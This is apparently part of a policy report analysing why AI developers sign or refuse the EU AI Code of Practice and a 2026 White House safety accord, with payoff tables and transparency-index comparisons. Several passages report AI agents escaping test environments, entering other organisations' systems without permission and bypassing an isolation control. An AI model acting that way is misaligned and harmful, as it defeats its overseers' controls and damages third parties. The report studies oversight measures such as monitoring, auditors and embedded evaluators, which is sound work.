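Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It argued that the Code would hold back innovation and said "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta also said it would find its own way to comply, as MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported. xAI called the parts it didn't sign "overreach", according to TechInformed.

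Complaints this broad could come from several motives, and a company has an interest in presenting its refusal as a matter of principle. Other companies' choices and Meta's own later choices help narrow down the motives.

**Copyright and documentation.** xAI signed the safety chapter, which covers the most serious risks, but refused the two on copyright and documentation, although signing those would have brought the same kind of benefit. The burden of the duties in those two chapters fits this decision well. It fits Meta's decision less well, because Meta signed no chapter when it could also have signed the safety chapter alone. Either that chapter was a burden for Meta too, or Meta had a reason that didn't depend on any one chapter. For both companies, the relevant burden is only what the Code adds to the law, which already requires every provider to have a copyright policy and publish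 a summary of its training data.

**Open release of model weights.** Meta has let people download some of its most advanced models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't easily monitor how they use it or withdraw it, so the safety chapter could be harder for Meta to follow than for a company that keeps its weights private. According to Arab48, the Act exempts some open-source models from part of the documentation, but not models with systemic risk. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release weights and did not sign, but Mistral releases weights and signed in full. Open release therefore doesn't prevent a company from signing, though signing may be more burdensome for a company with more capable models.

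A company facing copyright lawsuits may not want to put its practices in writing, just as American manufacturers feared what an ISO 14001 audit might uncover. But OpenAI and Anthropic also faced copyright lawsuits, and both signed the Copyright chapter. Fear of lawsuits could still have influenced xAI. Its choice of chapters can't show whether it was worried about legal risk or the work of complying, because either concern would lead it to refuse the Copyright chapter.

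Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This may have made it easier for companies to refuse, but it can't have been decisive by itself, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed in full.

**Bargaining with Brussels.** Meta has several disputes with the EU and might have withheld its signature to gain something in return. 24 Chasa's *„Мета“ обеща промени в „Инстаграм“ и „Фейсбук“, за да избегне европейска глоба* reports that in November 2026 Meta promised to make it easier for Instagram and Facebook users to report illegal content, after the Commission threatened a fine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. This shows that Meta makes concessions when a penalty is close, but it would also do so if it were simply weighing costs, so the episode doesn't favour the bargaining explanation.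 xAI has also had reason to seek goodwill since the Commission began investigating X, the social network that offers Grok. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users had Grok create sexualised images of children. There is no sign that xAI has offered to sign the other two chapters to improve relations.

### Meta's signature on another EU code

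In July 2026 Meta agreed to sign a different code under the AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), the company's head of public policy in Europe, writes in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that Meta had been putting the idea into practice since February 2024. The decision to sign is the best evidence about Meta's motives, because it shows that the company doesn't refuse EU codes on principle and that neither American opposition nor its disputes with Brussels stopped it from signing this one.

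The simplest explanation is that Meta signs an EU code when the commitments are close to what the company already does. But a signature in 2026 doesn't show why Meta refused in 2025, because its relations with the EU may have changed by then. Meta and Apple were also not among the first signatories of the EU AI Pact in September 2024, in which companies promised to start preparing for the Act before it applied.

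Meta's record outside the EU is also mixed. Meta and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Two months later, ten AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, but Meta and Google did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

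xAI does not appear on the European Commission's list for the labelling code, which had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026. Neither do Amazon and IBM, which signed the general-purpose Code in full. A company's absence from one EU code is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sign another.

The evidence still doesn't show whether Meta stayed out because of the cost of complying with the safety chapter or because it wanted to oppose the Code in public. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code, and a public comparison for Meta would help answer this. If Meta already did nearly everything in the chapter, cost would be an unlikely reason for refusing to sign it.

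### Signing one chapter at a time

The Commission kept xAI as a partial signatory by letting companies sign separate chapters instead of requiring them to accept the whole Code or none of it. Suppose signing any chapter is worth 4 to a firm, because it means less paperwork and fewer questions. The table shows what each chapter would cost two firms beyond what the law already requires.

| Chapter | Benefit | Cost to firm F | Cost to firm G |
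|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Transparency | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Copyright | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 11 |

If the firms have to sign every chapter or none, F refuses because its costs of 16 exceed the benefit of 12, while G signs and gains 1. If they can choose, F signs the safety chapter and gains 2, as xAI may have done, but G drops the copyright chapter because its cost to G exceeds its benefit. The firms sign three chapters in total under either rule, but letting them choose adds a signature to the safety chapter and removes one from the copyright chapter.

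That is an improvement if the convener cares more about safety than about copyright, and the loss on copyright seems to have been small in practice. Google signed all three chapters, even though it had complained about copyright and trade secrets. The official list names xAI separately as the only company that signed just part of the code, and other companies may have wanted to avoid that attention.

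A company that skips a chapter gives up the benefits of signing it, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

### Eight small firms that disappeared from the list

The number of signatories fell by a quarter in 2026, though no major developer left. About 26 companies signed at the start, and a newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 in February 2026.

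| Date of the official list | Full signatories | Partial signatories |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | xAI |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | xAI |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | xAI |

Eight names disappeared from the list between April and August. They were Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One firm, AI Studio Delta, joined. At least two of the eight, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, were early supporters, since they were on the list the European Commission (2025) published in August 2025.

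The European Commission gives no reason for the change on its page, and the firms don't seem to have explained it publicly. They may have withdrawn because the Commission would soon be able to enforce the rules, from 2 August 2026. Or the Commission may have removed them because they didn't develop general-purpose models. The timing fits both explanations. The Commission is unlikely to have simply removed all small firms, because little-known signatories such as Dweve and Open Hippo remained.

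The published membership list of the AI Office's signatory taskforce might also help. The Office set up the taskforce in February 2026 to discuss how to apply the Code, and most but not all signatories joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. If none of the eight ever joined, they had probably lost interest in the Code, or never had much to do with it, before their names disappeared.

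None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models, so they probably had little to comply with. According to TechInformed, Commission officials said in July 2025 that a model would generally count as general-purpose if its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. A company that adapts someone else's model would come under the same rules only if it used at least a third of that amount, which the officials expected to be rare. Many small AI firms build products on other companies' models and would fall well below either threshold.

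The Commission nevertheless let any "potential future provider" sign. A firm with no general-purpose model gave up almost nothing by signing, and was listed alongside Google and OpenAI. These firms had no poor record to hide, so this isn't adverse selection. But the number of signatories is a bad measure of the Code's reach, since Meta's refusal matters much more than losing all eight small firms would.

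### Enforcement since August 2026

A provider that didn't sign risked little in the Code's first year, because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can also test a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

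The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that the requests also reached Chinese companies, so Chinese developers have come under the AI Office's scrutiny despite not signing the code.

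According to Mondaq's account, companies were put in the second group for their silence, not for failing to sign. A holdout that published its summary and kept talking to officials could apparently have avoided that request. This makes signing somewhat less valuable, because a company can get part of the benefit without it. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the Code has become the standard for holdouts as well.

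Companies that sign the code can still face questions from the AI Office. In October 2026 the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

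This doesn't show that the Commission broke its promise of lighter supervision. It had said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the Code, not that it would leave them alone, and these two companies had suffered unusually serious incidents. Researchers would need to know which companies received requests to find out whether signatories face fewer of them, as Innes and Sam knew which plants the EPA had inspected. The Commission has not published the names of the companies it contacted in August.

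No major developer had changed its position in response to the new powers by 9 September 2026, when the European Commission's list still showed xAI as a partial signatory and did not include Meta. The first requests had come only about two weeks earlier, which left companies little time to reconsider. The law also gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A holdout that relies on older models therefore won't face the full burden of proving compliance without the Code until then, and it can still sign in the meantime.

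## The White House Accord of September 2026

Meta refused to sign the EU Code in 2025, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote a pledge himself a year later. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### How Zuckerberg came to write the terms

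*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The two sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles the major AI companies could all accept. He sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch at the White House the following week, and Huang helped persuade them to support it.

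These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but two news organisations arrived at them separately. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Semafor had three sources and Politico had five. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was probably the main author but not the only one.

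In mid-August he had told Trump that he opposed a stricter plan, according to a Politico report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The plan would have created an independent body to test advanced models for security risks before their release, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and senior officials supported it. The administration was also considering a looser, voluntary arrangement that Elon Musk favoured, modelled on the film industry's trade association.

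*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that in mid-September leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a standards body to test models before release. The accord creates no such body. Zuckerberg may have hoped that the accord would make one unnecessary, but no report establishes that this was his aim.

The threat of a law was weak. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the companies signed to avoid something, it was more likely a testing body or a law from a later Congress than an imminent White House rule.

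### Four layers and no penalties

The text fits on one page. IANS, an Indian news agency, quotes it at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
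2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that the companies will carry them out regardless.

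As signed, the accord had no penalties and no dates, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything or to stop developing a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments required both.

The accord's loose terms may help the companies legally. Each company is responsible for its own technology, and the accord doesn't set a common pace of development. That probably carries less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. Subscribers had sued several of the signatories over such a slowdown 11 days before the accord.

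### Who signed and who only attended

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but didn't sign, including Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, AMD chief executive Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir.

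| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed in full | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Nvidia | Signed | Joined later | Did not sign | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one chapter | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed in full | Did not sign |

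Microsoft and Amazon had signed all three earlier pledges, so a general reluctance to make safety promises can't explain why they are missing from the accord. Meta, Nvidia and xAI had each skipped at least part of one earlier pledge.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have given a reason for not signing. The outside auditor probably didn't deter Microsoft, because Nadella had publicly backed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies two weeks earlier. Bezos is no longer Amazon's chief executive and may not have been in a position to sign for it. Both companies also sell access to models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, which did sign, so they may have thought the accord already covered the models that mattered most. Or they may have been free-riding, since any goodwill the accord earned in Washington would benefit them too.

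The absence of AMD and Palantir is easier to explain. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, whereas AMD mainly makes chips and Palantir mainly builds software around other companies' models. Nvidia is also best known for its chips, but it did sign. It develops its own models, and Huang had helped promote the accord, so it would have been hard for him to leave his own company out.

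It isn't clear that any of the four companies refused to sign. Nobody has reported which executives received the draft, or whether everyone at the lunch had the chance to sign it. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that others could join later. If so, Microsoft and Amazon became holdouts in the following weeks, whether or not anyone had asked them to sign that day.

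Developers that weren't at the lunch had even less opportunity. In August, the White House had met with leading AI companies, including five of the six later signatories, to discuss how the government would handle frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller developers. A small company may be absent from the accord only because it had no access to the White House.

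### The drafter's advantage

A firm that writes a pledge can set terms close to what it already does. Suppose signing is worth 5 to each of three firms, in reputation and government goodwill. The government would accept either of two drafts. One requires an independent body to test every model before release, and the other lets each firm hire its own auditor.

| Firm | Cost of tests by an independent body | Cost of hiring its own auditor |
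|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 4 | 3 |
| R | 9 | 1 |

If the pledge requires independent tests, P and Q sign and R refuses. If R writes the pledge, it chooses the second draft and all three sign. P and Q support this draft because it costs them less too. R looks like a holdout in the first case and a leader in the second, although its practices and costs are the same in both. The second pledge has more signatories only because it requires less.

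The advantage is limited because R needs the other firms' signatures, so it can't write terms that suit only itself. The terms must also be strict enough to impress the government, or a signature is worth nothing. A drafter with very strong practices might instead write demanding terms that its rivals would struggle to meet, as Prakash suggests some advanced companies do with environmental standards.

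The accord looks more like R's draft. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends. The accord also leaves out subjects on which Meta has differed from its rivals or clashed with regulators. None of its four layers limits the release of model weights or mentions copyright.

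But we don't know how close the terms were to Meta's own practice. Deutscher doesn't say which company had adopted which practice, and Meta may have had to hire an auditor or set up a board committee to comply. Other signatories had also promised more than the accord required. Amodei had committed Anthropic to closer outside scrutiny earlier that month, and OpenAI had promised to match it, so the third layer added little to what either company had already agreed to do.

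Meta's record is some evidence that companies hold out because of a pledge's terms, not a fixed attitude to pledges. It refused the EU Code, which a regulator enforces, and signed the accord, under which it chooses its own auditor and faces no fine. But the accord also came from a president whose favour Meta had spent a year seeking, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Signing alongside him brought a political benefit that Brussels couldn't offer, so the terms may not fully explain Meta's choices.

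A preference for American pledges over European ones would fit both decisions, but it would not fit Meta's later signing of the EU's labelling code, which Meta said was close to its existing practice. A stronger test would be whether Meta signs a strict pledge from Washington or another undemanding one from Brussels.

### How the summer's security incidents changed the incentives

Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Meta had also reported an incident. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the accord's wording on hacking to these disclosures.

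The incidents probably made signing more attractive by making regulation more likely and by giving companies more reason to have something to show critics, customers and investigators. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had opened an inquiry into the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. As in the chemical industry after Bhopal, companies that had done nothing wrong could suffer from their rivals' accidents.

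All three companies with disclosed incidents signed, as Lenox's insurance argument would predict. But this could easily have another explanation, since companies that build the most capable agents are more likely both to have such incidents and to be invited to the White House. Disclosing an incident may also be a sign of honesty, since a company that looks less carefully will find fewer. Google, Nvidia and xAI also signed, though they had not disclosed any such incidents.

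The incidents also made signing riskier. A company that has promised to stop its models from hacking will look worse if one does it again, and the company can't be sure of preventing that. Deutscher notes that OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate the model behind the Hugging Face attack from the internet, but the model bypassed it. Such failures are a good argument for the second and third layers, because a company can have a control without knowing that it doesn't work.

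### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. An auditor under the accord might see only what a company chooses to show, while an embedded evaluator can watch training, talk to staff and look into decisions that are never published. The evaluator can therefore find more that would embarrass the company, which makes the promise riskier to keep and better evidence of the company's intentions.

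The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites posts by the chief executives Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Nadella in favour of embedding outside evaluators. But a post doesn't commit a company to a date or a contract, and by late November only Anthropic and OpenAI were known to have followed up the September promises with agreements.

The letter, which more than 100 people signed, also set conditions. Evaluators should have full control over what they write and no other significant business with the company. Companies should use several evaluators and be open about how much access each one has.

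Anthropic has partly met these conditions. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR's researchers have laptops, office space and the company's internal tools, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can ask METR to remove specific information, such as sensitive customer data, but METR may tell the public that it has removed information.

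METR is the only evaluator with that much freedom. Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access, and organisations at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy it pays directly for the work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, which conflicts with the letter's condition on other business ties.

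OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord but didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the company may be retreating from the stronger promise, though he hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

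If he is right about the retreat, the accord did harm that doesn't show in the number of signatories. A company that has made a demanding promise can sign a weaker one with its rivals and then ask the public to judge it by the weaker one. Without the accord, OpenAI would have had only Altman's promise to measure itself against. The agreements might have been just as limited, but OpenAI would have found it harder to claim that they fulfilled a commitment.

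Formal access may also be less useful if employees are afraid to talk, because evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

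### The first deadlines

The administration set up a task force to follow up on the accord. The task force formally adopted its charter in October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the signatories and agreed on the dates missing from the original text, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

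| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The deadlines make it easier to check whether signatories keep their commitments. The first is less than a month after the meeting, whereas the Seoul signatories had almost nine months to publish a framework. The accord is still not binding, although the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) said the meeting "adds heft" to it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made agreements with outside evaluators, so the auditor deadline mainly tests Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Outsiders can judge the results only if the companies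 name their auditors and say what the auditors may examine.

The White House listed the same six companies in December as in September, with SpaceX in place of xAI. No company appears to have joined in the two months between, even though the threat of regulation had grown. Democrats made gains in the November elections, and the new Congress is expected to be more wary of AI. That may have given the signatories a reason to agree to dates, but it apparently didn't persuade Microsoft or Amazon to sign.

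The signatories agreed to coordinate their work through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Forum, so they could have a say in the accord's standards without having promised to follow them.

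## Whether richer or more transparent developers sign

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the world, did not sign the accord. Meta, also very rich, refused the EU Code and then signed the accord. Single cases like these fit almost any theory about wealth, so comparing signatories with non-signatories across all four AI pledges is better.

### Fifteen developers and four pledges

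*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on how much they tell the public about their models. The table covers those 13, plus Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part. A question mark means that a developer didn't sign and that no public record shows it was invited. The EU Code column has no question marks because any provider could sign.

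Start-ups rarely publish their accounts, so the last column sorts companies into groups instead of giving their revenue. Established firms have large businesses besides AI models, and the index puts xAI among them because xAI includes the social network X. OpenAI and Anthropic form a separate group because Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (December 2025) described them as the most valuable private companies in history.

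| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 | Accord 2026 | Index score, 2025 | Wealth group, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | 95 | Established |
| Writer | ? | ? | Yes | ? | 72 | Start-up |
| AI21 Labs | ? | ? | No | ? | 66 | Start-up |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 46 | Most valuable start-ups |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 41 | Established |
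| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 39 | Established |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35 | Most valuable start-ups |
| DeepSeek | ? | ? | No | ? | 32 | Start-up |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 31 | Established |
| Alibaba | ? | ? | No | ? | 26 | Established |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | ? | 18 | Start-up |
| Midjourney | No | ? | No | ? | 14 | Start-up |
| xAI | ? | Yes | One chapter | Yes | 14 | Established |
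| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not scored | Established |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not scored | Established |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four pledges in full. Not counting xAI's partial signature, 27 signatures are missing from the table, and 17 may be missing only because nobody asked the company to sign. The EU Code is therefore the fairest test of which developers choose to join.

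### How the transparency index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does about misuse. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

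The average final score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but it doesn't show that its models are safe.

The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum placed in the middle, between fourth and ninth, with an average score of 38.4. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, Forum members scored higher than every other signatory, including IBM. The two results are compatible because the index also covers training data and computing power, which the leading developers guard from competitors. Forum members scored lower than other companies on those topics and slightly higher on questions about how people use their models.

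### The gap between signatories and the rest

The eight companies that signed at least part of the EU Code averaged 45.0, 11.2 points more than the other five, which averaged 33.8. Without IBM, the signatories' average falls to 37.9 and the gap to 4.1 points. Without IBM and Writer, the signatories average 32.2, below the companies that didn't sign.

xAI matters almost as much as IBM. Wan and colleagues count it as a signatory, but it refused the chapter on transparency. Counting it with the non-signatories widens the gap to 18.9 points, or 11.3 without IBM.

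A gap of 11.2 points between groups this small could easily be due to chance. Randomly splitting the 13 scores into groups of eight and five would put the larger group ahead by at least that much about 23% of the time.

The same calculation for the other pledges gives no consistent pattern.

| Pledge | Average score of signatories | Average score of others | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
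| White House 2023 | 47.8 | 34.6 | +13.3 | +3.8 |
| Seoul 2024 | 39.9 | 42.0 | −2.1 | −10.0 |
| EU Code 2025 | 45.0 | 33.8 | +11.2 | +4.1 |
| Accord 2026 | 33.4 | 45.3 | −11.9 | −4.7 |

The accord's signatories disclosed less on average than the other developers in the index. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, may never have had the chance to sign the accord, so the difference isn't evidence that transparent companies avoided it.

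How the researchers gathered information also affects the gap. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1, compared with 25.0 for the rest, partly because a company can reveal things that outsiders couldn't have found. Five of the eight Code signatories wrote their own reports, but only two of the five non-signatories did. Signatories lead by 7.9 points among companies that wrote their own reports and by 2 points among the rest.

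Agreeing to write a report may be a better sign of openness than the score. Of the seven companies that wrote one, five signed the EU Code in full. Wan and colleagues name 15 companies that did not write a report, and only four of those signed in full: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 16. This is some evidence that companies that agree to one voluntary request are more likely to agree to another, although some of the 15 may have had no model that the EU rules covered.

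### Whether transparency came before the signature

Transparent companies may be more likely to sign, or signing may make companies more transparent. The dates largely rule out the second explanation for the 2025 scores. Companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July. Companies could still add disclosures in August and September, but Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had not yet affected how much they disclosed. (One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the Code.)

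They think the Code did influence what companies wrote about. Google's latest safety framework, for instance, covers harmful manipulation, which the Code lists as a systemic risk.

Scores from May 2024, more than a year before the Code appeared, better show how transparent companies were before they decided whether to sign. Nine of the 13 companies were in both editions of the index. In 2024 the seven that later signed the Code averaged 51.9. Of the two that didn't sign, Meta scored 60 and AI21 Labs scored between 67 and 75. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives only AI21 Labs' later score, 66, and says it had fallen by less than ten points. Both non-signatories were among the three highest scorers of the nine in 2024, so a prediction based on those scores would have ranked them among the three most likely to sign.

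By 2025 the two groups scored almost the same, with signatories averaging 49.4 and non-signatories 48.5. The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and made several stricter. Comparing ranks among the same nine firms is a little more reliable, since all nine were scored on the new criteria. AI21 Labs fell from first to third, and Meta from third to eighth.

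Meta's decline was partly due to a real drop in disclosure. It published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in the 2025 index, and stopped disclosing some of what it had revealed about Llama 2. Meta had therefore become less open before it refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and both the reduced disclosure and the refusal may reflect a change in its attitude to outside scrutiny.

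But Mistral, whose score fell even further, from 55 to 18, signed the Code in full. Part of that fall came from a change in what the index measured. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report about a model whose weights anyone could download, while in 2025 the researchers compiled a report about a model Mistral kept private.

Mistral tells the public little but could still sign the Transparency chapter, because the chapter mainly concerns documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing these documents. A company's public disclosures are therefore a poor guide to whether it will sign that chapter.

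The AI Act requires both signatories and non-signatories to publish a summary of their training data, so later editions of the index could show whether signing has an effect only if they compare the two groups.

### Business customers and open models

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses explains its transparency much better than whether it signed. Wan and colleagues classify a developer as consumer-focused if it offers only a mobile app, business-focused if it only lets other firms' software use its model, and mixed if it does both.

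| Main customers | Average score | Signed at least part of the Code | Signatories' lead within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer) | 68.0 | 3 of 4 | 2.7 points |
| Both (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI) | 30.3 | 5 of 7 | 1.8 points |
| Consumers (Meta, Midjourney) | 22.5 | 0 of 2 | No signatories |

Among companies with similar customers, the gap between signatories and non-signatories nearly disappears. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know what data went into the model and how the developer tested it. It may also want evidence that the developer complies with EU law. Business customers could therefore lead a company both to disclose more and to sign, just as Ford led its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates by requiring them.

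This explanation is plausible but rests on few companies. AI21 Labs is the only business-focused developer that didn't sign. The classification is crude. It groups Meta with Midjourney as a consumer company, although Meta also gives away models that businesses use.

Open release doesn't explain why signatories score higher. The five developers whose flagship models anyone could download averaged 50.0, compared with 34.9 for the eight that kept theirs private. But only one of the open developers, IBM, signed the Code, while seven of the eight closed developers signed at least part of it. If openness were the main influence on both signing and scores, signatories would have scored lower than the others.

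The open developers also differ widely. IBM and AI21 Labs disclose a lot, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average about 30. Stanford HAI warns against assuming that a company that releases its model weights is open about anything else. People can download a model without learning what data the developer used or how it assessed the risks.

### Whether rich companies sign more often

Rich companies may be more likely to sign because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every firm. If following a pledge takes a small team that costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but only 0.001% for a company with revenue of $100 billion. Larger firms were also more likely to join Responsible Care and 33/50.

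The 15 developers in the table show no such pattern for the EU Code. Four of the eight established firms signed in full, as did four of the seven start-ups. Writer signed although it told the index's researchers that its flagship model cost only about $7 million to $8 million to build. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba could easily have paid for a compliance team, so the fixed cost can't explain why they didn't sign.

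One reason may be that complying with the Code takes more work for some companies than for others. The Safety and Security chapter, the most demanding part, applies only to the most advanced models, which usually come from rich companies. A company with a cheap model probably avoids that chapter, so Writer may have had much less to do than Meta would have had.

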